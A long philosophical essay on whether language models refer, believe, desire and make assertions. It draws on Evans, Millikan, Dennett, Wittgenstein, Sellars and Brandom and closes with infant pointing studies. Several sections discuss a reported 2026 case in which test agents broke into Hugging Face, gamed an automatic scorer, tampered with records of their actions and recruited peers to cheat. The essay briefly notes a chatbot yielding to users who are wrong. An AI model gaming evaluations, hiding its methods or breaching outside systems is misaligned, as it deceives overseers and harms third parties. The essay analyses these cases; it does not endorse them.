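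The philosopher Gareth Evans divided the users of a person's name into producers, who know the person and can recognise him, and consumers, who pick up the name from others. Most people who talk about the mathematician Peano are consumers. Grindrod argues that a model can also use names meaningfully, but not as a producer. Ruth Millikan's theory explains meaning by function. The heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Similarly, people keep using the word "regret" because it helps them tell each other about regrets, and a model that writes the word is continuing this practice. On such a theory, "I'm worried" could keep its usual function even when nothing in the model is worried, just as a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping.

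### The objection that training passes on only statistics

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false, but denies that its names are connected to their bearers by chains like Peano's. He argues that people in a human chain understand whom others are talking about, while training uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which. He compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, which would give the same result whatever the books meant.

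Lederman and Mahowald's example of a photocopier suggests a reply. A photocopier responds only to the ink on the page, but its copies have meaning because it reliably turns words into words. The meaning of the output depends on which features of the original the process preserves, even if the process operates on something much simpler. The comparison with counting also misses an important difference, which is that a tally of the word "and" doesn't use the word. A model writes "Peano" because people wrote it, and mostly in the same sorts of sentences. Wheeler's evidence about training is also rather weak, since he relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works. One of the answers he prints includes the claim that word probabilities "encode semantic knowledge".

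Wheeler thinks the meaning comes from the designers, who built the system to give true answers. He gives the example of his bank, which sends automatic messages to "Samuel" at an email account he shares with his son, who is also called Samuel. Each message refers to one of them, though nobody at the bank has either in mind. The messages can do this because someone decided what would go where the name appears. As Stone and Stojnić point out, nobody at an AI company makes such decisions about a chatbot's sentences. Lederman and Mahowald add that if two teams built the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other as a chatbot, it would be odd for only the chatbot's text to have meaning.

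### Names that nobody has used before

The hardest case for the middle position is a name that the model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald imagine asking a model to draw a new picture out of text characters, name parts of it, and describe the picture using those names. The model might draw a rooster and a frog and call the frog Fred. No earlier speaker can have used "Fred" for this frog, because it didn't exist until the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They assumed that models could do this task and gave GPT-4 a simpler one: pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name, and state true facts about the person. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was later executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre.

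If the model has no intentions, perhaps the name gets its reference from someone else's. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- **The people who rated the model's responses.** But a model that had only been through pretraining could probably do the task too.
- **The designers.** A thermometer can show a temperature nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But the example of the two teams counts against this answer.
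- **The user who asked for the name.** But the same request could come from a program that generates prompts at random, and the name would still seem to refer.
- **The readers.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but readers could also make sense of a sentence that the wind happened to trace in sand, which means nothing.

They think a simpler explanation is that the model itself intends "Fred" to stand for the frog. This counts as evidence of real intentions if interpretationism is true, meaning that to have attitudes is to behave in ways those attitudes explain well. They acknowledge that one could instead deny that invented names mean anything, though that would mean calling apparently meaningful text meaningless. Pepp suggests that the model might have something less than a full intention, and just have the frog in mind in a basic way that doesn't depend on language.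 Evans's theory, as Grindrod applies it, seems to make the problem worse, since a new name needs a producer and a model can't be one.

Stone and Stojnić say that no intention is needed for the words to have meaning. Suppose a friend draws the same picture and writes, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant to name them the other way round. They hold that Fred is still the frog, because the sentence and the picture determine which animal each name refers to. They say the same about a friend who describes Marion Starlight as GPT-4 did but was trying to describe Paul Barras, another figure of the Revolution. In their view the text is about Robespierre. Luke's text was about Peano because his word had a history that could override his false belief. A new name has no such history, so the comparison with Luke doesn't support readers who feel that the friend's text is about Barras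 and gets him wrong.

Their answer works well when the model explains the new name in ordinary words. "Fred is the frog" introduces the name using words with inherited meanings, so even a bibliotechnist could accept that "Fred" refers to the frog. The answer works less well if the model never says which animal is Fred but uses the name consistently as it redraws the picture. Then the name may be connected to the frog only by something inside the model, which could be an intention or a simpler state that keeps track of the frog.

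### Meaning from the connections between words

Causal theories work best for names and for words like "water". It is harder to see what would start the causal chain for "justice". Piantadosi and Hill, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, give another example, the perpetual motion machine, which we understand even though none exist. They turn to conceptual role semantics, which says that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of other concepts. Part of what "regret" means, for example, is that people regret things they have done and wish they had done otherwise. People use these connections whenever they write, so a model can learn them from text. The learner with Harnad's Chinese dictionary could only follow links from one word to another, but on this theory those links are part of what gives the words their meaning.

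One objection to the theory is that if a word's meaning depends on its whole network of connections, a change anywhere in the network could alter the meaning of every word in it. Two friends who disagreed about when people should feel regret would, strictly speaking, mean different things by "regret". A defender can say that similar roles are enough, but must then explain which similarities count. This problem, known as holism, is no worse for models than for people.

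The objection about truth is more serious. We can learn from the connections between words that if the train leaves at four, it doesn't leave at five, but not which train the sentence is about or what would make it true. The same gap appears in the Twin Earth thought experiment, where "water" has the same connections on both planets but refers to different liquids. One solution would be to say that causal history determines what words refer to, and conceptual roles account for the rest of their meaning.

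It is also unclear whether a model has the right connections. Ned Block, who developed a version of the theory, thought that conceptual roles must also link what a system senses to what it does. A model that handles only text lacks this link in any straightforward sense, though one that takes in images and operates tools comes closer. Millière and Buckner also doubt that statistical correlations between words amount to inferences. A model might write "wishes she hadn't" after "regrets" without treating one as a reason to accept the other.

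### What a meaningful sentence leaves open

If the middle position is right, the chatbot's "I'm worried you'll regret it" has its ordinary meaning, even if nothing in the model counts as worry. Stone and Stojnić point out that it doesn't follow that the chatbot has asserted anything. They call meaning "a low bar" that a system can meet without having a mind.

It also doesn't follow that the chatbot understands the sentence or wants the user to wait. A photocopier could produce the same sentence by copying someone's letter, and the sentence would mean the same thing. Lederman and Mahowald think most of what models write could get its meaning from human writing in this way. But they took the invented names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own.

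## The case that models have beliefs and desires

Lederman and Mahowald's argument from invented names relies on interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Some philosophers who believe models have minds also rely on this view. Others think we can start without any theory, because anyone who talks to a chatbot can see that it understands questions and answers them.

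### Beliefs as the best explanation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out what the laws of physics imply. From the design stance, we assume it works as its makers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives his example of a chess program, whose next move is easier to predict by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by following its calculations.

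Interpretationists hold that having beliefs and desires is just behaving in complex ways that the intentional stance explains best. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's definitions of both. A person desires an outcome if she tends to do what would bring it about in a world where her beliefs were true. She believes something if she tends to do what would satisfy her desires in a world where that belief and her others were true.

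Each definition depends on the other, so we can't identify a belief or a desire from a single action. A chatbot that writes "I'm worried you'll regret it" might want the user to hold back and believe she listens to warnings, or it might want her to go ahead and believe she does the opposite of what she's told. More behaviour would help us tell which. If she mentioned that she always follows advice, a chatbot that wanted her to go ahead should start encouraging her. The best explanation is roughly the one that fits the most behaviour with the fewest special assumptions and keeps predicting correctly in new situations.

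Interpretationists hold that if attributing beliefs to a system explains its behaviour in every situation anyone tries, there is no further question of whether it really has them. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. An engineer uses a ship's centre of gravity to predict whether the ship will capsize, and it isn't a fiction, even though nobody expects to find it by taking the ship apart. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a weaker claim, that attributing beliefs is a useful strategy that implies nothing about the system's real nature. Of the two views, only interpretationism supports the claim that models have beliefs.

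On the stronger reading, inner workings aren't directly relevant to whether something has beliefs. Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a giant table, would therefore have beliefs if its conversation were good enough. Many philosophers find this hard to accept and think a believer must also have the right kind of inner states.

### What a false belief explains

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security problems, some of them possibly unsolvable. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 of the agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems, so they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and how to fool it. They put nearly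 all their effort into making the answers look legitimate, which included tampering with records of their own actions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents mistakenly expected the scorer to read their records and fail them if they had got an answer in the wrong way.

An intentional description makes sense of what the agents did. They wanted to pass and believed that the scorer would inspect their methods, so they tried to hide them. The description also predicts that if they had believed the scorer only compared answers, they would have handed in the answers they had and left Hugging Face alone. Researchers could test this by telling new agents that the scorer ignores methods.

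The same prediction is hard to make without mentioning a belief. The agents' training had rewarded success, which may explain why they cheated, but not why they spent days hiding the cheating from a check that didn't exist. A sceptic could point out that the agents had read a paper about the test, and that text about a check tends to lead to text about evading it. An interpretationist can accept this, since people also get false beliefs from what they read.

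The agents' desires are less clear. Some agents risked failing their own tests to run experiments that would help others learn how to cheat. An agent that only wanted to pass wouldn't do this unless it thought it had already failed, which is what one agent told another while urging it to take part. Wijk and colleagues also describe a general inclination among the agents to help their peers. But if we add a new desire whenever an agent does something surprising, the intentional stance can explain anything. A desire to help is worth adding only if it also predicts other behavior, such as agents sharing what they know when they have nothing to gain.

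### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the boldest position in this debate. They hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, which knows and wants things and makes plans. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it, and believes what it knows.
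3. Answering a question is a speech act, and so an action.
4. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has the goal of carrying them out.
5. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They treat the first step as an observation and the later ones as reasonable inferences that further evidence could overturn. They don't claim that having a mind is nothing more than behaving in a certain way. This lets them reply to Searle's Chinese room that the possibility of a machine that talks without understanding doesn't show that ChatGPT is one. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, it's reasonable to conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent.

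But the evidence against Jones would be much weaker if he were a pathologist, because his job would explain the knife and the corpse. Similarly, training a model on text by people who had beliefs and desires would make it sound as if it had them too, whether or not it did.

Cappelen and Dever defend the first step by saying that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. They put our reliability at well over 99 per cent, since we hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or the reverse. They also object to settling on a theory of understanding before looking at the models, because biologists could find frogs long before anyone had a theory of what makes something a frog. However, people were just as confident that whales were fish, so confident classifications can be wrong.

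Even if our judgments about what has a mind are reliable for people and refrigerators, they may not be reliable for something as new as a language model. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so nobody had to distinguish having a mind from talking like someone who has one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move and saw a story of pursuit and fear. Some people also credited ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, with understanding.

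Cappelen and Dever reply that the illusion ELIZA created didn't last. In one transcript, a company vice-president who didn't know he was talking to ELIZA complained that "this is ridiculous" after ELIZA had written four sentences. The impression that current chatbots understand us has survived far longer conversations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* objects that models become less accurate in long conversations, but people make mistakes too, and we don't conclude that they have no minds. Its better objection is that a more capable chatbot might produce a longer-lasting illusion.

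### Whether "answers" is literal

Cappelen and Dever offer several tests of whether people who say that ChatGPT answered their question are speaking literally or only loosely, as someone does when calling a lawnmower uncooperative. Someone who says that her refrigerator is angry with her will take it back if a friend asks whether refrigerators can get angry. But someone who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it, and may add that it gave her several routes. We can also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered our question. Simon, a person, literally answered it, so it would be strange if the same word were literal for him and loose for ChatGPT.

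They also consider whether users are playing make-believe, like children who use leaves as teacups. Children can stop the game or decide that the leaf is now a boat, but chatbot users never seem to stop, and they don't decide one day to treat "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as a question about Hitchcock films.

These tests make a good case that "answers" is literal, but a word can be literally true of something that has no beliefs. A passenger might say that the timetable told her when the last train leaves. If a friend asked whether timetables really tell people things, she could say yes and point to the line. She could also say that the timetable and the station guard both told her. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, points out that nobody minds saying that a forklift lifts things, though once only people and animals did. We can usually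 infer that a person who lifts a box meant to, but we can't infer this about a forklift. Similarly, "ChatGPT answered" might be literally true without supporting the later steps about beliefs and intentions.

Cappelen and Dever can fairly say that Claude, unlike a timetable, answers follow-up questions and corrects itself. But then their evidence for beliefs is this flexible behaviour, and we need to know whether beliefs explain it best. They think that if Claude keeps answering questions about Spain correctly without knowing anything about it, its success is an unexplained fluke. This overstates their case, because Claude's training offers at least the outline of another explanation.

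Someone could also accept every inference in the argument but reject its conclusion, and therefore also reject the initial observation that models answer questions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that models have no intentions. If answering requires intentions, then models never answer anything. Accepting the inferences doesn't settle which way to reason, so a lot depends on how much we trust the initial observation.

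The argument also shows less about motive than its conclusion suggests. A chatbot that intends to answer a question has the goal of answering it, but it may not care what the person does with the answer. In the case of the friend who repeated a secret, the argument could show that the chatbot meant to give advice, but not that it wanted the user to hold back.

### Stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein check models against existing theories of the mind, an approach that Cappelen and Dever reject. They begin with whether models have inner representations. Different theories require that inner states carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, or result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence that models meet all of these conditions. Some of it comes from an experiment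 on a model that learned to play the board game Othello.

Nearly every theory of belief and desire requires dispositions to act as well as representations of the world. A map represents a city, for example, but has no beliefs or desires. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that models have such dispositions inconclusive. They worry that a slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. They aren't worried that chatbots mostly act by producing text, since a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires.

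A stable disposition to pursue a goal would survive changes that have nothing to do with the goal. If a chatbot wanted a user to hold back from confronting someone, it should give the same advice whether she wrote "Should I confront her?" or "Is confronting her a good idea?" If the advice changed with the wording, we would find it hard to say which outcome the chatbot wanted. But not every change in advice is evidence against a stable goal. "I've finally decided to confront her" gives the chatbot new information about the user, and a friend might also respond differently to that.

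The same problem makes some of the positive evidence hard to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An older ChatGPT model made more generous offers if it had already played the other role. They take this kind of behaviour as a sign that models can plan around other players. But the earlier round also added text to the prompt, so the change could be another case of this sensitivity.

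They suggest two ways to defend the idea that models have desires. One is to treat each conversation as a separate agent, so that a chatbot playing chess wants to win and the same chatbot writing a poem in another window doesn't. This fits the way people use chatbots, but it almost rules out instability, because any change in behaviour between conversations could count as a change of agent. The other is to explain the varied behaviour by a single goal, such as pleasing the user. This is easier to test, because it predicts that advice will shift towards what the user seems to want to hear, and that rewording a question without revealing any preference will make no difference.

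Agents that write software are better evidence of goals, because they divide a large task into parts and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still have doubts, because users set these agents' goals, each session starts from nothing, and training may produce a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first two doubts are not very strong. An employee can want to finish a task that her manager chose, and in the Hugging Face case, the task was to solve security problems, but fooling the scorer was the agents' own idea. Some agents also now keep memories between sessions. The third doubt is more serious, since an agent that pursues a goal persistently in one project may not pursue it in other circumstances.

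Goldstein and Levinstein therefore leave the question open. They expect it to become easier to answer for those who think beliefs must be inner states with the right causal role, because researchers can examine everything inside a model. Interpretationists need to see how models behave when the wording and circumstances change.

### Thermostats, chess programs and anthropomorphism

A common objection to interpretationism is that it is too easy to satisfy. We could say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 18. But this adds nothing, because we can already predict from the design stance that the heating will come on. The thermostat also has only one way to get what it supposedly wants, and it won't look for another if the boiler breaks. The agents in the Hugging Face case, by contrast, tried many ways to fool the scorer.

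Chess programs are a harder case, because the intentional stance helps people predict their moves. An interpretationist can say that these programs have very limited beliefs and desires, all about chess, and that no sharp line separates them from us. This is consistent, but it makes the claim that models have desires less striking. If a chess program can want to protect its queen, then a chatbot could want the user to hold back without feeling anything like a friend's concern.

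*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* compares seeing a mind in fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud. Even the phrase "ChatGPT says" encourages us to imagine a speaker. This is a good reason not to rely on first impressions, but the case for beliefs in the Hugging Face agents rests on what they did about a check that didn't exist, not on how human they sounded. Masley adds that avoiding human terms can also mislead people, when it suggests that a system lacks abilities it has. Anyone who refused on principle to describe the agents as hiding something would have had trouble predicting what they did next.

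The philosopher David Chalmers proposes the idea of generalised attitudes, which play some of the roles of beliefs or desires but need not match the human versions. A person who believes that an examiner will check her working usually keeps that belief from one day to the next, and may feel anxious about it. An agent could have a state that guides its actions much as a belief would, but lasts only as long as its task and involves no feeling. Researchers could then ask what such a state is about and how long it lasts without first deciding whether to call it a belief. The idea is less helpful to the user who wonders whether the chatbot really wants her to hold back, because she probably means wanting in the human sense.

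## The case that speaking requires answering to norms

Beliefs and desires help explain what a speaker does, but not whether she is using her words correctly. Some philosophers think correctness is more basic, and that understanding a word means being able to use it correctly and treating one's own use of it as open to correction. On this view, a chatbot that writes "I'm worried you'll regret it" is saying something only if it can answer for those words when the user questions them.

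A norm is a standard that behaviour can meet or fail to meet. Pullum's *Rules of Grammar* contrasts rules with scientific laws and with descriptions. Drivers can break a speed limit but not a law of physics, and it makes no sense to talk of violating a chemical analysis of canal water. A use of words can be incorrect even if nobody notices. Pullum's example is a sentence describing Watergate as a disaster "from which" Nixon's second term would never "recover from", where a reader may miss the extra "from". A norm is also not always an instruction. A spy pretending not to be a native speaker has good reason to get the grammar wrong.

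### What makes the next step right

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way.

The pupil has apparently taken the instruction to mean "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 and so on". His earlier answers fit both this rule and the teacher's. More examples wouldn't exclude every alternative, because any finite run of numbers fits endlessly many rules. The teacher could explain the rule in other words, but the pupil might take those in an unexpected way too. What makes 1002 the right next step?

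Saul Kripke gave a version of the problem in 1982. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. By "plus" she might have meant addition, or she might have meant a function that Kripke called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Her past answers fit both addition and quus. If she meant addition, the right answer to "68 plus 57" is 125, and if she meant quus, it is 5. Pullum explains that Kripke is asking what fact about a person could settle the answers to all the sums she might ever do. Her disposition to answer 125 isn't enough to settle them, because people are also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and that doesn't make the mistakes correct.

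The same difficulty arises for a language model. Its weights determine how likely it is to give any reply to any prompt, including prompts nobody has tried. But they determine its mistakes in the same way as its correct answers, so the standard for telling mistakes from correct answers must come from something other than the weights.

Developers face a practical version of this problem. Suppose raters reward a chatbot for thousands of true answers. The ratings fit the rule "say what is true", but they also fit "say what raters will take to be true". The agents in the Hugging Face case, for example, tried to fool their scorer. To find out which rule a model's behaviour fits better, developers have to look at cases where the two rules call for different answers.

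### Training someone into a practice

Wittgenstein thought that following a rule belongs to a shared practice, and that a child enters the practice through training. In *Coming to Language*, Moyal-Sharrock describes how a child who has hurt herself cries, and adults teach her exclamations and later sentences to use instead. Wittgenstein compared this early teaching to the training of animals, which uses example, reward and punishment. Moyal-Sharrock stresses that the child must also acquire an attitude to mistakes, so that in time she can judge for herself whether a word makes sense in a new situation.

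Learning a language can't all begin with explanation, because a child with no language couldn't understand the explanation. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, shows how training can come first. He distinguishes rules about how things ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. "Dogs ought not to jump up at visitors" is a rule of the first kind, and a dog can conform to it without having any idea of a rule. But it implies that the dog's owner ought to train the dog, and she can follow that second rule only if she understands it. Elsewhere Sellars notes that people can play canasta because someone wrote and published the rules, but that language can't have started this way.

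Parents reason about a child much as the owner does about her dog. The child ought to say "This is red" when she looks at something red, so they encourage her when she does and correct her when she says it of something blue. At first she only makes noises that sound like words. They become words as she learns how they function, including what follows from them and how "I'll raise my hand" leads to raising it. Her "This is red" can be correct even though she didn't decide to say it. Sellars compares this to sorrow for someone bereaved, which is the right response but isn't felt on purpose. Eventually she learns to talk about talking, and can criticise her own and other people's use of words. She can then knowingly follow rules about what a speaker ought to do.

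Post-training resembles the early part of this story. Developers think a chatbot's answers ought to be accurate, so they reward accurate answers, and the chatbot can conform without any concept of accuracy. It is less clear whether models reach the later stage. They can explain how to use the word "regret" and criticise a text that misuses it, even one they wrote. Claude has also graded responses for Anthropic, though the company chose the standards. Parents also choose the standards they teach, but Sellars expects a full member of the linguistic community to be able to form new standards and use them to reshape the language.

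### One assertion, from challenge to retraction

Robert Brandom built on Sellars's work to describe conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. *Are conversational large language models speakers?* (Piwek, 2024) summarises the two main ideas. An assertion commits the speaker to some things and rules out others, and it lets others ask what entitles her to make it.

Suppose Ann looks out of the window and tells Ben that it's raining. She is committed to what follows from this, such as the street being wet, and she can't consistently add that it's a dry day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, Sellars thought that inferences like the one from rain to wet streets are part of what gives a sentence its meaning. Ben asks how she knows, and she points to the wet tiles on the roof opposite. If he accepts this, he is entitled to repeat her claim and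 refer anyone who doubts it to her.

Then Ben notices a man hosing down the roof. The tiles no longer support what Ann said, so she should find another reason or take it back. If she takes it back, she is no longer committed to the street being wet, and Ben can't keep repeating the claim on her authority. Her commitment was something like a debt, not a feeling. She could have had it without thinking about it, and it existed partly because other people would hold her to what she said.

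A parrot that squawked "It's raining" whenever it heard rain might be as reliable as Ann. But it wouldn't go on to expect wet streets, and it wouldn't withdraw the claim because of the hose. Chatbots are much better at drawing consequences and withdrawing claims. In an example from Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?*, a user asks a chatbot what Paris is known for, and it mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user explains that she meant Paris, Texas, the chatbot apologises and tells her about the replica Eiffel Tower there. It has made the moves that Brandom's game requires, but it may not be committed to anything.

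### Whether a speaker has to care

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Ann presumably cares whether she is right about the rain, or at least whether Ben thinks she is reliable. If she cared about neither, it would be hard to see why his question would matter to her.

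Piwek defines speaking as a social activity in which the speaker cares how others assess what she says, and assesses what they say in turn. In July 2024 Piwek challenged two chatbots' answers to a multiplication of two large numbers. Google's Gemini always agreed with the user, even when the user was clearly wrong, while ChatGPT always offered to recompute. Piwek says neither behaved like a speaker who cares. But someone who cared a lot about being right might also redo a long multiplication when another person questioned it. Gemini's habit of giving in is better evidence of not caring, but further training could reduce it, and that wouldn't necessarily show that the improved chatbot cared.

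Almotahari's own argument is more surprising, because it starts from what we owe to chatbots:

1. A cooperative speaker has a kind of respect for her partner. She is disposed to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly.
2. If one partner in a joint activity has this respect, the other owes it in return, since otherwise he would be taking advantage of her.
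3. We don't owe chatbots this respect.
4. So chatbots don't have it for us, and are not cooperative speakers.
5. Asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do.
6. So chatbots can't assert anything.

To show that a conversation creates obligations, Almotahari imagines a woman asking a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help. He says yes and starts to explain, but she cuts him off, says she was just curious and wishes him luck. She has treated him badly. But a user who closes the tab while a chatbot is still replying owes it no apology.

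Almotahari then uses the conclusion about assertion to question whether chatbots understand language, borrowing a comparison from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Someone who could sort finished chess games into wins and other results, but didn't know that players try to win, wouldn't understand what winning is. Similarly, understanding truth involves knowing how to aim at it when making assertions, and Almotahari thinks this requires respect for the listener. If chatbots can't have that respect, they don't understand what it is for a sentence to be true, and it is unclear how they could know what the sentence means.

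The argument is weakest where it moves from what we owe chatbots to what they are like. Almotahari suggests that we owe this respect only to those whom disrespect can harm, for example by making them feel small. If so, we may owe a chatbot nothing simply because nothing can harm it. It could still be disposed to give proper weight to what the user wants, which is all that the first step requires. And if the chatbot's only goal in the conversation is to help, a user who closes the tab once she has her answer isn't ignoring that goal.

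Caring may also make no difference to performance. In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) adopts Brandom's view that the norms for using words give them their meaning. People who follow these norms leave patterns in their writing, and a model can infer the norms from those patterns. Bender and Koller expected their octopus to fail when asked for advice during a bear attack. Gubelmann argues that if it also listened to two islanders who were experts at fighting off bears and talked about nothing else, it could give good advice without ever connecting the word "stick" to a stick.

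Gubelmann (2024) adds in workshop slides that, on Brandom's view, the model still wouldn't understand what the words mean. The two claims are consistent. Someone could learn to predict a club's decisions perfectly by studying decades of its minutes without becoming a member or being bound by its rules.

One argument, which draws on Kant, is that the model lacks goals of its own. Speaking is a kind of action, and on this view only something with its own goals can act. Even a single-celled organism works to keep itself alive, whereas a watch has only the purpose its maker gave it. One way to test whether a chatbot acts is to imagine that it gave terrible advice about hunting deer. If it wouldn't make sense to ask whether the chatbot had malfunctioned or had deliberately misled the hunter to protect the deer, then the chatbot isn't acting.

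By 2026 this test no longer gave a clear result against models. In the Hugging Face case, agents tampered with records of what they had done, and "malfunction" is a poor description of such well-aimed behaviour. People's goals also have outside sources, in evolution and upbringing, so a Kantian can't dismiss the agents' goals just because they came from training.

### Whether a penalty is a sanction

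Post-training may seem to give models what these philosophers say they lack. Leighton points out that raters tend to prefer responses that admit mistakes and express suitable uncertainty, so training makes such responses more likely. If a chatbot calls Sydney the capital of Australia and a user corrects it, it will probably apologise and agree that the capital is Canberra. Developers also penalise incorrect answers with low scores.

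Punishing someone for misusing words, perhaps by laughing at her or no longer trusting her, usually works because she minds. In training, a low score is just a number used to adjust the weights, and this would work equally well if nothing in the model minded. Sellars compares training to the natural selection that produced the dances of bees, which didn't require anyone to punish the bees that danced badly. He thinks a trainer's corrections only have to change what the learner does, at least in the early stages. Piwek thinks a speaker also has to care about the assessment itself.

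The timing also differs, because developers usually apply these penalties before they release a chatbot, and its weights don't normally change during a conversation. When the user objects that the capital isn't Sydney, her objection just becomes part of the text the model uses to predict its next words. She may stop trusting the chatbot, but that is a sanction only if the chatbot wants her trust. So whether anything could count as a sanction for a model depends on whether it wants anything.

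### Conforming to a norm and following it

Leighton concludes that models are sensitive to norms but not responsible under them. A responsible speaker recognises a claim as her own and accepts that it binds her, while a model only adjusts its behaviour. Leighton's evidence is that a chatbot may apologise for naming Sydney, then name it again in a new conversation. It may also argue that an action is right in one conversation and wrong in another, without any pressure to reconcile the two.

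Repeating the mistake is weak evidence that the model doesn't own its claims, because a person with amnesia could do the same and still be responsible for what she says today. Failing to reconcile the two arguments is stronger evidence, but an agent with a memory might record its claims, notice that two of them conflict, and write to the user to withdraw one. Leighton says that retrieving a claim isn't the same as owning it, and that better training won't close the gap. But if no behaviour could show that a model owns its claims, the failures Leighton describes can't show that it doesn't.

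The difference between conforming to a norm and following it is partly testable. Someone who follows a norm acts because of it, so she should keep to it under pressure to do otherwise. A chatbot that follows the norm of asserting only what is true should not give in when a user insists that Australia's capital is Sydney. It should also correct its own mistakes when nobody has noticed them. A chatbot that has only learned to apologise when challenged would do neither. Like asking Wittgenstein's pupil to continue the series past 1000, these tests can't exclude every alternative rule.

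They also can't show that a chatbot is committed to what it says. On Brandom's account, Ann is committed to what she says partly because other people hold her to it, so commitment doesn't depend only on what happens inside the speaker. Leighton thinks we should hold the people who develop, deploy or rely on a chatbot responsible for its claims. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating a chatbot as a proxy for someone else leaves a gap, because a speaker's responsibility is to a particular listener. Either chatbots don't speak, or we need a broader idea of responsibility.

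The user who was thinking of confronting her friend could run into this gap. If she later asked why she would have regretted the confrontation, nobody at the company could answer for the advice as a friend would, because nobody there had an opinion about her situation. Only the chatbot could offer her reasons, and it would have no obvious way to make amends if they were bad.

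## How children learn to use words correctly, and how training compares

Wittgenstein and Sellars only sketched how adults train a child to use words correctly. Psychologists have since studied the process in experiments. Infants want to get things, share things and tell people things before they have the words for it. A language model learns the words first, and people disagree about whether it ever comes to want anything from a conversation.

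### Pointing before talking

Most infants begin to point at around their first birthday. Psychologists traditionally thought infants pointed to get something or to share their interest in it. In *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest*, Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2004) varied how an adult reacted when infants pointed. The infants pointed more often over the session when the adult looked back and forth between them and the object and showed emotion about it, so they seem to have wanted her to share their interest.

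A later experiment found a third reason infants point, which is to give other people information they need. In *12- and 18-Month-Olds Point to Provide Information for Others* (Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues, 2006), an adult did a dull job in front of an infant, such as punching holes in paper. She then lost track of both the hole punch and a second object, and looked around, puzzled. The 12-month-olds pointed to the object she needed on 24 per cent of trials and to the other one on 9 per cent. For 18-month-olds the figures were 35 and 10 per cent. Most of this pointing came before she asked where the object was, so the infants weren't just responding to a question. They also never whined for the object and rarely reached for it, which suggests that they didn't want it for themselves.

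It is less clear how much one-year-olds understand about what other people know. In *Twelve-month-olds communicate helpfully and appropriately for knowledgeable and ignorant partners* (Liszkowski, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2008), two objects slid to the floor, but an adult saw only one of them fall. On 37 per cent of trials, infants pointed first to the object she hadn't seen fall, and on 26 per cent they pointed first to the other. The difference was small and appeared only for whichever object fell second. A simpler experiment with one object also found that infants pointed more when the adult didn't know where it was. The evidence is stronger for 18-month-olds. In *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs*, Tauzin, Call and Gergely (2024) placed a toy that infants wanted behind another object, and the infants changed how they pointed so that their partner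 wouldn't pick the wrong object.

Southgate, van Maanen and Csibra argue in *Infant Pointing* that one-year-olds point to ask for information rather than to give it. The hole-punch experiment can't rule this out because the adult had used only the object she later looked for, which may have made infants more curious about it. She used both objects in the follow-up, so curiosity explains that result less well.

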